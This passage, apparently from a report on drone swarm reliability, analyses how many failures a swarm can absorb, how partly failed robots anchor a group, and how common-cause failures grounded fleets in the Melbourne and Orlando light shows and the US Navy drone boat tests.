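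Selection can affect even a detailed scientific paper. Brown and Adams analysed the session of 16 November, now the best documented, partly because the network had no outages that day, so the logs were consistent. Distinguished visitors also came to watch that day, and according to Adams and colleagues, the operator stepped in to clear blockages earlier than usual because of them.

Simulated vehicles also make the reported swarm sizes harder to interpret. Later in the same session, the team added 30 simulated vehicles, and the operator deployed 103 different vehicles in total, so at least 73 of those were real. The simulated drones neither blocked the real ones nor got blocked themselves, and they carried out their tasks automatically. Counting them makes the swarm look larger without adding the physical interactions of a larger swarm.

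The most awkward gap is in the logs. When a vehicle lost contact with the Raytheon team's central software, the system did not record its data, so the record was least complete when something was going wrong. A recorder on board each drone would fill part of that gap. At Fort Campbell, the Navy centre that organised the exercise also ran its own software, which logged vehicles' tracks and detections. If organisers published such logs, along with the number of attempts and the failures they had expected beforehand, outsiders could check a claim of success without relying only on the team's own account.

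## Working out how many failures a swarm can absorb

Spare drones are the main reason to expect loose coupling in a swarm. Whether they provide slack depends on how many working drones the task needs at once and on how a failed drone affects the others.

### Parallel work and teamwork

Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, distinguish parallel work from teamwork. In parallel work, such as photographing separate strips of coast, any robot can complete the task alone, and extra robots only speed it up. Teamwork depends on robots interacting, so one robot cannot produce the result alone. Drones that relay a video signal from one to the next over a mountain are doing teamwork, because a gap in the chain stops the signal. A swarm may do both if its drones search separately but send their pictures home along a chain.

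When drones work in parallel, larger swarms are much more likely to have a survivor. If each of *N* drones has an independent probability *p* of failing, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − *p*ᴺ. With ten drones that each fail half the time, at least one survives in 99.9 percent of missions. *Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) points out that this formula is wrong for a swarm that depends on teamwork, because it counts a single surviving drone as a working swarm.

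A better model for teamwork is a *k*-out-of-*N* system, which works as long as at least *k* of its *N* members do. Its reliability is the probability that it is still working at time *t*:

*R*(*t*) = sum, for *i* from *k* to *N*, of C(*N*, *i*) × *s*ⁱ × (1 − *s*)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, where *s* = exp(−*t*/*M*)

Here *s* is the chance that a single robot is still working, *M* is its mean time to failure, and C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* robots from *N*. The formula adds the probabilities of having exactly *k* survivors, exactly *k* + 1, and so on up to *N*.

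Bjerknes and Winfield calculated the reliability of a swarm of ten robots whose task needs at least five, meaning the chance that at least five still work. They assumed that each robot's mean time to failure was 480 minutes, a figure from a two-year study of 13 robots of other makes. After 100 minutes, each robot has an 81 percent chance of still working, and the swarm's reliability is about 0.995. After 480 minutes, each robot's chance has fallen to 37 percent, which leaves fewer than four working on average, and the swarm's reliability is 0.29.

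The same formula shows how much depends on *k*.

| Working robots needed | Reliability after 100 minutes | Reliability after 480 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | over 0.999 | 0.99 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.995 | 0.29 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.41 | 0.001 |
| 5 of 20 | over 0.999 | 0.91 |
| 10 of 20 | over 0.999 | 0.16 |

If the task still needs only five robots, adding ten spares to a swarm of ten raises its reliability after eight hours from 0.29 to 0.91. Spares therefore loosen coupling for this kind of failure. But if the larger swarm takes on a larger job that needs ten robots, its reliability after eight hours is lower than that of the original ten. Commanders who use every extra drone to cover more ground have no more slack than before.

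Keeping the spares on the ground does not avoid the problem. *Robust Fleet Sizing for Multi-UAV Inspection Missions under Synchronized Replacement Demand* (2026) models a mission that fails if even one replacement request comes when no drone is ready to fly. It warns that a good success rate per request does not guarantee a good success rate per mission. For example, if each request has a 99 percent chance of being met and a mission makes 50 independent requests, all 50 succeed only about 61 percent of the time.

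The *k*-out-of-*N* formula also assumes that failures are independent, which they are not if the drones share a flaw, and that a failed robot no longer affects the others. Bjerknes and Winfield tested what happens when it still does.

### The experiment with ten e-pucks

Winfield and Nembrini listed six faults that a robot could develop and worked out how each would affect five behaviours of a simple swarm. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had a minor effect and six were potentially serious. In those six, the faulty robot stopped moving or turned on the spot but stayed in contact with the others. A total breakdown of the robot was the least harmful fault to the swarm.

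Bjerknes and Winfield tested this kind of fault on ten e-pucks, which are small two-wheeled laboratory robots. The robots had to travel together to an infrared beacon, and each flashed infrared light so that the others could sense it. Each robot steered away from any that came too close. If it went 2.5 seconds without having to do so, it turned towards its estimate of the group's centre.

The researchers limited each robot's beacon sensor to detecting whether light was reaching it, so the robots could not steer straight for the beacon. Robots in the light kept a slightly larger distance from their neighbours than robots in the shade. This difference made the group drift towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute. This emergent behaviour needed at least five robots.

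The researchers then made robots fail in two ways. A dead robot lost all its functions, including its infrared signal, and became an obstacle for the others to drive around. A partly failed robot lost its motors but kept signalling. Its neighbours still counted it when they estimated the group's centre, so they kept turning back towards it and it acted as an anchor.

Bjerknes and Winfield measured recovery time, from the failure until the last robot in the moving group escaped the failed robot's influence. They did ten runs for each type of failure. The baseline in the table is how long the group would have taken to leave a failed robot behind if the failure had not slowed the group.

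| Failure | Mean recovery time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 328 seconds | 174 seconds |
| One dead robot | 387 seconds | 132 seconds |
| Two dead robots | 453 seconds | 172 seconds |
| One partly failed robot | 879 seconds | 417 seconds |
| Two partly failed robots | 1,279 seconds | Not given; four of ten runs failed |

One dead robot delayed the swarm by about a minute, while one partly failed robot delayed it by more than nine. With two partly failed robots, the swarm did not reach the beacon in four of the ten runs. The mean of 1,279 seconds presumably covers only the six successful runs, so it understates the harm. Even in those six, as many as three healthy robots stayed behind with the two failed ones, leaving five, the minimum for the group to keep drifting.

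Ten runs are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. Four failures in ten give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 12 to 74 percent. The difference between dead and partly failed robots is still large enough to be convincing, and it fits the known mechanism.

*Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Millard, 2016) describes a run in which one fault led to a second problem. One robot's motors failed after 300 seconds, and the group stuck to it, except for two robots that broke away. Those two then blocked some of the beacon's light, which weakened the drift that might have freed the rest. At 600 seconds the group was still stuck, but the two robots had moved aside and the light was reaching it again. By 1,100 seconds most of the group had escaped and rejoined the two at the beacon, leaving one healthy robot behind.

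Every robot in that run except the one with failed motors was working as designed. The shadow is a good example of Perrow's interactive complexity, because the light sensors and the failed motors had no direct connection. Anchoring is now a known hazard, so if designers ignore it and a swarm fails that way, the result is a component failure accident.

### Why a larger swarm can be less reliable

Bjerknes and Winfield went on to argue that adding robots would eventually make this swarm less reliable. Their argument starts from two relationships. The swarm's speed falls in proportion to 1/√*N*, and its diameter grows in proportion to √*N*. Since a robot can fail anywhere in the group, the swarm has to travel half its diameter, on average, to leave the failed robot behind:

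recovery time = (half the diameter) ÷ speed = (*D*√*N* / 2) ÷ (*C*/√*N*) = (*D* / 2*C*) × *N*

*D* and *C* are constants for the swarm's density and speed. If the number of robots quadruples, the distance doubles and the speed halves, so recovery takes four times as long. Ten robots took a measured 879 seconds, or 87.9 seconds per robot, so a swarm of 40 would take 3,516 seconds, nearly an hour.

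A larger swarm also has more failures per hour, so the expected number of failures during one recovery grows roughly with *N*², while the number the swarm can tolerate grows only with *N*. Bjerknes and Winfield put that tolerance at a tenth of the swarm, because their ten robots always recovered from one partial failure but not from two. With *k* at 90 percent of *N* and a mean time to failure of eight hours for each robot, the *k*-out-of-*N* formula gives these results.

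| Robots | Recovery time | Failures tolerated | Failures expected during one recovery | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 1 | 0.3 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 2 | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4 | 4.6 | 0.51 |

Above about 35 robots, the expected number of failures exceeds the number the swarm can tolerate. By 100 robots, reliability is close to zero. Better hardware raises this limit but does not remove it. Tripling the mean time to failure to 24 hours, the figure Millard reports from a later study of mobile robots, raises the swarm size at which reliability is 0.9 from 20 robots to 70.

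These figures come from a model, and the researchers tested no swarm larger than ten robots. The model assumes that the swarm stays circular, that every failure is an anchoring failure, and that the one-tenth limit holds at any size. Its failure rate comes from other robots, and Bjerknes and Winfield suspected that e-pucks might break down more often because of their battery connectors. The reliabilities for 10 and 40 robots each cover one recovery period, which differs in length between the two swarms.

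The result is especially sensitive to how recovery time grows. If recovery time only doubled between 10 and 40 robots, instead of quadrupling, reliability at 40 would be about 0.91, so the figure of 0.5 deserves little confidence. The argument behind it is stronger, because any swarm in which failures arrive faster than the group recovers will eventually stop working.

Later simulations partly support the effect of size. Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025), in *Bugs with Features*, simulated flocks of 25 to 60 small wheeled robots, some of them stuck in place. Healthy robots again clustered around the stuck ones. With the same percentage of stuck robots, larger flocks seemed to lose their common direction more easily.

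O'Keeffe (2025), in *Anticipating Degradation*, found a case in which a larger swarm withstood failures better. Simulated robots collected items and carried them through corridors, and each robot had to stay linked to the base through a chain of others. In a swarm of 10, healthy robots collected a median of four items each when nothing failed and none when a fifth of the swarm had motor faults. In a swarm of 20, the median was five in both cases. In an open arena where robots knew their own positions and needed no chain, the same share of motor faults hardly affected the healthy robots.

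O'Keeffe's result suggests that spare robots can keep a swarm working together if they can fill the gap a failure leaves. The spare e-pucks could not, because the failed robot was holding them back too.

### From wheeled robots to drones

If all of a quadcopter's motors stop, it falls, so it does not hold its neighbours in place, which is the most literal form of anchoring. From then on it resembles a dead e-puck, though it may hit something below.

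Drones can still fail partly. A drone that hovers because its navigation software has crashed, but keeps broadcasting its position, could attract neighbours much as a stationary e-puck does. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop, but it can circle. Bjerknes and Winfield treated an e-puck turning on the spot as equivalent to a stationary one, so a circling aircraft might have the same effect on a flock that tries to stay together. A drone that can only fly slowly would slow its neighbours through the alignment rule. These are inferences from the flocking rules, and whether they hold depends on how strongly the designers have set attraction and alignment.

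*Failure-Sentient Composition For Swarm-Based Drone Services* (Alkouz, Bouguettaya and Lakhdari, 2023) considers a group of drones that has to deliver several packages within a minute or two of one another. It distinguishes a hard failure, in which a drone crashes or stops operating, from a soft failure, in which its performance declines, for example because it uses more battery power. Since the drones must stay together, one weak drone affects the whole group's speed and charging stops.

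This is extreme teamwork, because a single hard failure counts as failure of the whole swarm. If each of ten drones has a 99 percent chance of completing the trip, the group has only a 90 percent chance. Alkouz and colleagues propose predicting which drone will weaken and planning the route to allow for it. In their example, slowing the whole group from 105 to 70 kilometres an hour saves enough energy to skip a charging stop, so the swarm arrives earlier than it would have on the original route.

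One-way attack drones are usually at the other end of the scale. When many Shaheds fly separately to their targets, one that breaks down does not slow the rest. Suppose an attacker needs three hits on a target and each drone has an independent 50 percent chance of getting through. Ten drones succeed about 95 percent of the time, and 20 succeed more than 99.9 percent of the time. Spares therefore do loosen coupling for massed drones, except when a single cause can disable many at once.

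An estimate of how many failures a swarm can absorb is less secure when attack drones divide up the targets among themselves. If a drone with a faulty seeker claims a target and keeps renewing its claim, the others will leave that target alone. Ten drones with two such faults could leave two targets unhit while working spares circle nearby, because the spares can't take over those targets until something releases the claims.

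An assessor can adapt the e-puck test to drones. The test crew would first remove drones one at a time to find *k*, then make a drone hover, circle, fly slowly or broadcast an old position while the rest carry on. Timing the recovery at two or three swarm sizes would show how recovery time grows with swarm size, which Bjerknes and Winfield had to estimate. The expected number of failures during one recovery is then roughly *N* × recovery time ÷ mean time to failure.

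For example, suppose a swarm of 50 drones recovers from each failure in two minutes, and each drone runs for an average of 20 hours before failing. The expected number of failures awaiting recovery at any moment is 50 × 2 ÷ 1,200, or about 0.08, so the swarm has ample slack. If recovery takes an hour, the number rises to 2.5, and the swarm needs to tolerate several failures at once. Mathematical models can narrow down what to test. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* describes work that adds faults to a model of a swarm to find the ratio of faulty to working robots the swarm can tolerate.

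### Noticing that a drone has gone silent

Many recovery systems look for missing messages. *LAEI* (2026) describes a mothership that watches for abnormal status reports and missing heartbeats, the regular signals a drone sends to show that it is running. The mothership then divides the lost drone's work among the others. This central monitor is simple, but it adds another part that every drone depends on.

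Drones can also do without a central monitor. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (Horaira, 2026) simulates drones that each claim a position in a formation and pass their claims to neighbours. A claim loses half its strength after a set interval unless its owner renews it, and it expires after seven such intervals, when less than 1 percent of its strength is left. If a drone crashes, its claim fades and another drone can take the position. After half the drones vanished without warning, the swarm restored the formation in 96 to 100 percent of runs at normal difficulty.

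*Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024) provides some evidence from hardware. Its real and simulated groups reorganised themselves after losing up to two-thirds of their robots. Aerial robots that failed landed on the spot.

These are strong results for graceful degradation, but in all of them the failed machine drops out of the group. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) reports further tests in which failed robots become unavailable, and notes that they do not guarantee worst-case performance. The e-puck results suggest that a swarm copes more easily with a robot that disappears than with one that partly fails. A robot whose motors have failed but whose radio works will keep sending heartbeats and renewing its claims. Horaira's design partly guards against this by making a drone give up its claim if it makes no progress towards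 its position for a set time. That would not help if a drone's camera failed after the drone had reached its position.

### Noticing that a neighbour behaves oddly

To catch partial failures, drones have to compare what a neighbour does with what it should be doing. In Millard's method, each robot simulates how its neighbours should have moved and treats a large difference from their actual movement as a fault. This can work even when the faulty robot has not detected its own fault.

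Shefi and colleagues tried a simpler check for robots that rely on cameras. A moving robot has trouble telling whether a neighbour is moving, because its own motion shifts the whole picture. Their simulated robots therefore stopped for about 0.6 seconds at a time, looked for neighbours that had not moved, and then drove on for one to two seconds. While moving, they ignored distant stuck robots and avoided nearby ones, so stuck robots no longer attracted them.

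The check also introduced a new error, because two healthy robots that paused at the same moment could each classify the other as stuck. In a flock with no faults, each robot misclassified between one and two neighbours on average. When robots consistently avoided the neighbours they had classified as stuck, the flock split into groups heading in different directions. Shefi and colleagues reduced the problem by making each robot treat such a neighbour as faulty only half the time, at random. With 8 of 40 robots stuck, the flock then kept a common direction much better than without the check, although the pauses slowed it when few robots were faulty.

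Perrow's warning about safeguards applies here, because the check was a safety measure that created a new way for the swarm to break up. Fixed-wing aircraft could not use the method because they cannot pause, and drones with good measurements of their own speed would not need it.

A drone can also stay useful after the swarm rejects its faulty data. In *SwarmRaft* (2025), when the group flags a drone's position as wrong, software recalculates it from the positions of trusted neighbours and their measured distances to the drone. If false alarms leave too few trusted neighbours, the drone falls back on its own motion sensors. It then still has a position estimate, but errors in motion sensing build up over time, so the fallback provides only minutes of slack.

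### Repair, retreat and early warning

Leaving failed robots behind works only for a while, because each escape shrinks the group and eventually it has too few members for teamwork. Bjerknes and Winfield called the escape "self-repair", but Millard objects that it repairs nothing. Bjerknes and Winfield themselves proposed something closer to an immune system, in which robots would find faulty members and stop them from harming the rest.

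*An immune-inspired swarm aggregation algorithm for self-healing swarm robotic systems* (Winfield, Timmis and colleagues, 2016) took up that idea. In its method, healthy robots surround a failed robot to contain and repair it, as immune cells surround an infected cell. This would be hard for drones in flight, but they could contain a fault by keeping their distance from the failed drone and discarding its data.

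A separated drone may also be able to return to its group. *A Case Study in Recovery of Drones using Discrete-Event Systems* (2026) calls recovery from failures of individual robots "insufficiently addressed". It develops a decentralized way to guide a drone back after a temporary fault while keeping it away from dangerous areas and places without a signal.

O'Keeffe argues for acting before a robot fails. Many faults develop slowly, as a sensor weakens or dirt builds up on a motor, so a robot may have time to return to base. The simulations compared two policies. Under the predictive policy, a robot with a developing fault returned to base for maintenance or replacement. Under the reactive policy, the robot shut down where it was, and a new robot started from the base.

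The shut-down robots sometimes got in the way. Healthy robots spent extra time driving around them and so were more likely to fail nearby, which made the obstacle bigger. In corridors, shut-down robots could block the way completely. Dead e-pucks had been mostly harmless, but there were at most two of them, in an open arena.

When an imperfect detector identified faulty robots, ten robots in the open arena collected 110 percent more under the predictive policy than under the reactive one. Much of that gap arose because the detector flagged robots too early for the reactive policy. The predictive policy did about as well as shutting robots down at the ideal moment in most cases, but much worse with five robots that depended on a communication chain, where each departure mattered more.

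It makes sense for reusable drones to fly home early, and the farther they are from base, the earlier they have to leave. One-way attack drones don't return, so their crews would have to find developing faults before launch.

### A design for drones that fail partly

*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) addresses partial failure in drones. "Fail-operational" means that the system keeps working after a fault instead of shutting down safely. In the paper's design, each drone carries a safety monitor on separate hardware, so a crash in the swarm software cannot disable the monitor. The monitor rates navigation, propulsion and communication as normal, degraded or failed, and the drone shares these ratings with its neighbours as a "health vector".

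In the paper's example, one motor on a six-rotor drone loses 40 percent of its thrust. Within 50 milliseconds the monitor detects the fault, and by 100 milliseconds it has limited the drone's speed and changed how the remaining motors share the load. Neighbouring drones receive the new health vector by 200 milliseconds and have reassigned the drone's search area by 500. The weakened drone then becomes a radio relay.

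The swarm reassigns tasks by auction, and each drone's bid reflects its distance from the task plus a penalty for poor health. The penalty on a degraded drone is infinite for jobs that need agility, so it can never win one, but finite for relay work, which it can still be given. This stops a faulty drone from holding on to a task, provided that the monitor detects the fault. A drone that loses reliable navigation lands, and one that loses contact with the others flies home, so neither stays to mislead the group.

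The safety case depends heavily on the monitor. At the assumed failure rate of the flight computer, the monitor has to catch more than 99.91 percent of the faults that threaten flight to keep uncontrolled crashes below one per ten million flight hours. The paper sets a limit of 100 milliseconds for containing a motor fault and gives 80 to 150 milliseconds as the time typical drones would allow. A drone with the paper's example values would allow only about 93, so it could tip too far before the monitor finished.

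Giacomossi and colleagues have not built or flown the system. They assume that the monitor and the mission computer fail independently, but note that a shared power supply could make both fail together. The extra computers and wiring add weight, so the design is meant for drones of more than 10 kilograms. Many attritable drones would have to rely on simpler measures instead, such as a rule that lands any drone that stops making progress.

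## Checking whether drones can all fail together

Spare drones protect a mission only if the drones fail for separate reasons, as the *k*-out-of-*N* model assumes. In a common-cause failure, one event or shared flaw disables many drones at once. Even a scripted fleet, whose drones do not coordinate or influence one another, can lose most of its members within minutes this way.

### What one shared event does to the odds

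Suppose 100 drones take off and each has an independent 5 percent chance of failing. On average, five fail. The chance of losing 20 or more is:

sum, for *i* from 20 to 100, of C(100, *i*) × 0.05ⁱ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ⁱ ≈ 0.0000001

That is about one in ten million. Now add a 1 percent chance of an event that disables all 100, such as a faulty software update:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0000001 ≈ 0.01

The chance that all the drones fail together is now about one in a hundred, nearly 100,000 times as high as before. Almost all of it comes from the shared event, so halving each drone's own failure rate would barely change it.

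Adding identical drones would not help either. If a commander sends 200 drones for a job that needs 81, independent failures will almost never stop the mission, but the shared event will still disable the whole fleet once in 100 missions. Adding drones can even make a shared failure more likely if they all rely on something with limited capacity. Wilkins, in *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing*, quotes a finding from US Navy tests that reliance on the satellite internet service Starlink "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load".

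A shared cause can also weaken every drone without completely disabling any. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* relays a statement by the US drone maker Anduril that electronic warfare early in the war in Ukraine left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15 percent. In the earlier example, an attacker needs three hits and each drone gets through half the time. That rate could be an average over two kinds of day. On half of all days, the defender jams and each drone has a 12.5 percent chance of getting through. On the other days, each has an 87.5 percent chance.

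| Drones sent | Success if each drone has an independent 50 percent chance | Success if jamming affects all drones on half of days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95 percent | 56 percent |
| 20 | over 99.9 percent | 73 percent |

The average drone performs equally well in both columns. An assessor who knows only that average would greatly overestimate what the spares add.

Testing drones one at a time does not reveal this problem. A maker could fly a single drone 10,000 times and learn its failure rate precisely without finding out how often 100 fail together. To be 95 percent confident that joint failures occur in fewer than 1 percent of launches, testers would need to launch the whole fleet about 300 times without a joint failure. Those launches would also need the same mix of weather and jamming that the fleet will meet in use. Few programmes can afford that, so the assessor also has to look for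 shared causes directly.

### What identical drones share

| Shared item | How it can affect many drones at once | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The same input triggers the same fault in every drone | Give several drones the same bad input on the ground |
| Updates | A faulty update reaches the whole fleet, or a good one reaches only part of it | Compare versions and settings on every drone |
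| Maps and coordinates | One wrong entry shifts or mixes up the flight paths | Have a second person measure the position independently |
| Satellite navigation | Jamming or a false signal misleads every receiver | Block the signal during a test |
| Radio network | An outage cuts off every drone | Switch the network off in mid-mission |
| Weather limits | The wind exceeds every drone's limit together | Send one drone to the working height first |
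| Safety responses | All drones stop, land or turn for home at once | Trigger the response for the whole fleet, first in simulation |

Some shared items lie far outside the fleet. In August 2025, a global Starlink outage interrupted a US Navy test and left two dozen drone boats drifting off California for almost an hour. According to Marine Link (2026), Navy officials realised that they had hit a "single point of failure". The outage also affected millions of other users, and adding more boats on the same service would not have kept the test going.

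The boats were tightly coupled to Starlink, and this matters for the coupling score even if the boats had no effect on one another. An assessor should therefore score the loss of each shared item separately, as they would the loss of a single drone or of messages.

### Melbourne, 2023

During a light show over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne on 14 July 2023, 427 of the operator's 500 drones ended up in the water, and divers recovered 236 of them. This common-cause failure is unusually well documented. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau published its official investigation as *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025). The title calls the fleet a swarm, but these were massed drones, since each followed its own script of timed waypoints and had no sensors for avoiding the others.

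All 500 drones were the same model, with a wind limit of 8 metres per second. Thirteen minutes before launch, the crew measured 7 metres per second at ground level, and the pilot in command pointed out that the wind was likely to be stronger higher up. The operator's wind plan included the option of sending up a single weather drone to check, but the pilot did not know about this option.

The wind reached the limit almost as soon as the drones took off, and 85 of them were soon showing errors. The fleet still moved out over the harbour on schedule, and the wind there rose to 18.5 metres per second, more than twice the limit. At one point 397 drones were out of position. Drones in the upper layers dropped into the lower ones and collided. The pilot ordered the fleet to hover, but the motors could not provide enough lift in that wind, and most of the drones sank into the harbour. The control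 computer lost contact with almost 400 drones within 20 seconds.

The ATSB's summary attributes most of the descents to automatic failsafe modes, but its detailed analysis supports a different explanation. Most of the drones were still in the hover mode that the pilot had ordered when contact was lost, and they did not have enough power to hold position.

The operator owned another 636 drones of the same model, with the same wind limit, so these spares would have been useless that evening.

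The wind also made the show's exclusion zone, the area kept clear of people, less effective. The operator sized the zone to contain a drone flying at full speed with a tailwind of 8 metres per second. The pilot left 47 to 54 metres, although the operator's table required 70 metres at a height of 400 feet. The ATSB calculated that a tailwind of 16 metres per second would have required more than 100 metres. An assessor should therefore ask whether an event that disables the drones would also defeat the safeguards meant to contain them.

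In Perrow's terms, this was a component failure accident. The manufacturer had published the wind limit, the crew knew that strong wind was dangerous, and the losses can be explained without considering how the drones interacted.

### Orlando, 2024

On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements set out 500 drones for a holiday show at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, again with scripted flight paths. The shared flaw was in the coordinates. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, several drones did not accept their launch data shortly before the show. The crew rebooted the fleet and removed two drones that still had faults.

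The final findings followed in September 2026. WDBO's *NTSB* (2026) reports that someone had entered a show centre about 5 metres from the intended place, so the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths. Several paths crossed during take-off, and drones collided. The show's heading was also wrong by about 7 degrees, and the misalignment brought the flight position about 18 metres closer to the spectators. About 48 drones, roughly a tenth of the fleet, either fell and were recovered or were lost in the lake. One drone hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest and seriously injured him.

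The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to position the show's centre over the launch site, and the FAA, the US aviation regulator, suspended a remote pilot's licence for safety violations at the show. The investigators also found that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to check such settings. An independent measurement of the centre could have protected all 500 drones, but adding 500 more would not have helped because they would have received the same wrong centre. Sky Elements now has the chief pilot or a second-in-command carry out a check before launch.

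Both accidents are relevant to swarms because the drones in a swarm can share wind limits and coordinates, as those in a scripted fleet do, and can also share the rules for how they react. The accidents are not evidence about emergent behaviour, because the drones involved did not respond to one another.

### The drone boats of May 2025

In May 2025, the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's control software. A Wall Street Journal extract in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* describes boats that rejected their inputs, automatically idled and became a potential hazard to other vessels. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen boats idled. Crews towed them to shore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m.

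The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software configuration immediately.

Anduril attributed the failure to a software fault and said engineers had fixed it before testing resumed. In Chomsky's account, the company argued that large exercises, which bring together systems built on different assumptions, are the right place to find such problems. That is a fair defence of the exercise, since a fault like this may never appear in a test of one boat. Anduril also called its reported failures a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests, according to The Daily Upside. This is less reassuring, because tests of many different products, often one machine at a time, provide little evidence of how often a whole fleet will stop.

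The public accounts do not explain why the boats rejected their inputs. A software flaw in every boat would look much the same from the dock as a bad configuration sent to all of them. Better software testing would address the flaw, but guarding against a bad configuration requires a check on whatever sends it out.

### When everyone stops at once

A boat that idles in calm, empty water can usually wait for a tow, and so can a dozen boats. Idling is more dangerous in a busy channel, and another boat can hit a stalled one, as happened in the Navy's July 2025 test. Aircraft are less able to stop safely. Hovering drains the battery, and in Melbourne it required lift that the drones could no longer produce.

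A response that is safe for one drone can be hazardous for the fleet. The Melbourne drones could fly back to their launch site on command, but the ATSB warns that sending the whole fleet back would probably have caused multiple collisions, because the drones could not detect obstacles. Even with perfect collision avoidance, a fleet might not have time to land. If 100 drones turn back with five minutes of battery left and the landing area can take one every five seconds, 60 will land and 40 will run out of power.

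The boundary response in Melbourne was harsher. A drone that crossed the geofence, the electronic limit of the flying area, automatically turned back. If it stayed outside, its motors shut down. Dropping one stray drone into closed-off water may be better than letting it reach a crowd. But if a false satellite signal made the entire fleet appear to be outside the boundary, the same rule could bring down every drone, including those over people.

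After the collisions, the Orlando pilot judged it safer to let the remaining drones finish the show, because pausing it would have meant recovering them in mid-air. They landed without further incident. One good outcome does not prove that he was right, but continuing can be safer when the remaining drones are working and their paths are clear.

An assessor can test a response that all the drones share by triggering it across the whole fleet at the worst moment in the mission. The fleet passes if the drones can stay in the resulting state until someone reaches them, or can land without getting in each other's way. The test should also include the event that would normally trigger the response. If the drones are meant to hover because of wind, for example, testing the hover command in still air doesn't show whether it will work when it is needed.

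### Mixing hardware and software

One remedy is to make the drones less alike. Suppose 50 of the 100 drones use one design and 50 use another, and each design has an independent 1 percent chance of a flaw that disables all its drones. If the mission needs 40 drones, it generally fails only if both designs fail. The chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, compared with one in 100 if all the drones share one design.

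If the mission needs 81 drones, however, mixing designs makes failure more likely, because losing either design stops the mission. The chance of failure rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent. Mixing therefore helps most when each design can do the job alone, which means buying at least twice as many drones as the job requires.

The designs also have to differ in the part that fails. Russian jamming of satellite navigation disrupted Anduril's Ghost drones in Ukraine. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that "everyone was having problems" with jamming. The spokesperson had an interest in spreading the blame, but the claim is plausible, since drones from different makers often depend on the same satellites. If half of the 1 percent risk comes from satellite navigation and both designs use it, mixing their software can't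 reduce the chance of losing everything below 0.5 percent. A second design that navigates by camera would be more useful than one from a different maker that also relies on satellites.

Variety can also create new interactions. Suppose one design hovers at 50 metres when it loses its radio link, while another flies home at 50 metres. Each response may be safe in a fleet of its own kind, but in a mixed fleet the returning drones fly through the hovering ones. Flocking rules pose a similar problem. A safe alignment weight depends on how old a drone's measurements are, so drones with different sensors may need different weights, and someone then has to test how the combination behaves.

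Some variety arises by accident. In Orlando, an adjustment to the show's centre reached 498 of the 500 drones, so two had different positions. Sky Elements had also changed its standard geofence buffer from 5 metres to 1 metre 12 days earlier, but the pilot's laptop still had the old setting.

The Melbourne operator had bought its drones in two batches, six months apart, and the second came with a new version of the control software. That version displayed the wind speed measured by the drones in flight. Neither pilot knew about the display, and it gave no alarm when the wind passed the limit. The ATSB recommended that the operator make sure all pilots understand software changes before flying. Each additional design or version gives people more to learn, so a mixed fleet may be more loosely coupled but also more complex.

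A cheaper measure is to update drones at different times instead of building them differently. Engineers can install an update on ten drones, fly them separately, and update the other 90 only if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from faults that appear quickly, but it doesn't protect against faults that appear only at full fleet size, like the overloaded radios in the OFFSET exercises.

### Human judgement as a source of variety

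Scharre argues that a flaw in one autonomous weapon will be present in all others of the same type, so large numbers could attack the wrong targets at the same time. People also make mistakes, but they differ, so another person in the same situation may decide differently. A person can also recognise that the situation has changed and depart from instructions that an autonomous system would carry out even when they no longer make sense.

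Using several operators can provide a lot of protection if their judgements are independent. Suppose ten operators each control ten drones, and each operator has a 10 percent chance of accepting a false target. The chance that all ten accept it is one in ten billion. If one operator approves the target for all 100 drones, the chance that every drone is sent against a false target is one in ten. Requiring a person's approval therefore does not by itself supply the variety in Scharre's argument, although that person may still catch a machine's mistake.

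Shared training and information also make people's errors more alike. The crews at Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse both cut back the emergency cooling water in response to similar readings. In Melbourne, both pilots overlooked the same wind display. Ten operators who see the same false picture may all make the same mistake, for the same reason that ten identical drones would.

Disagreement within the crew must also be able to stop a launch. The Melbourne pilot raised doubts about the wind at show height, but the copilot, who was also the company's chief remote pilot, replied that they just had to get off the ground. With a client waiting and other tasks to finish, the pilot took no further wind readings and launched. The operator has since added fixed points in the launch sequence where the crew must decide whether to continue, and it now sends up one drone to measure the wind before launching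 the rest.

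## Deciding what people command and what the swarm decides

When a swarm's flight goes wrong, people or the drones themselves have to decide what to do. People may understand the problem better, but drones react faster, and the response may require both understanding and speed. Perrow thought complex, tightly coupled systems create a dilemma about authority that no organization can fully escape.

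### Perrow's dilemma

Tight coupling favours centralized authority, in which a few people at the top make the decisions or write the procedures that everyone else follows. When processes are fast and follow a fixed order, people have no time to confer, so everyone has to respond immediately and consistently. Perrow added that only the top levels of such a system have a complete view of its state.

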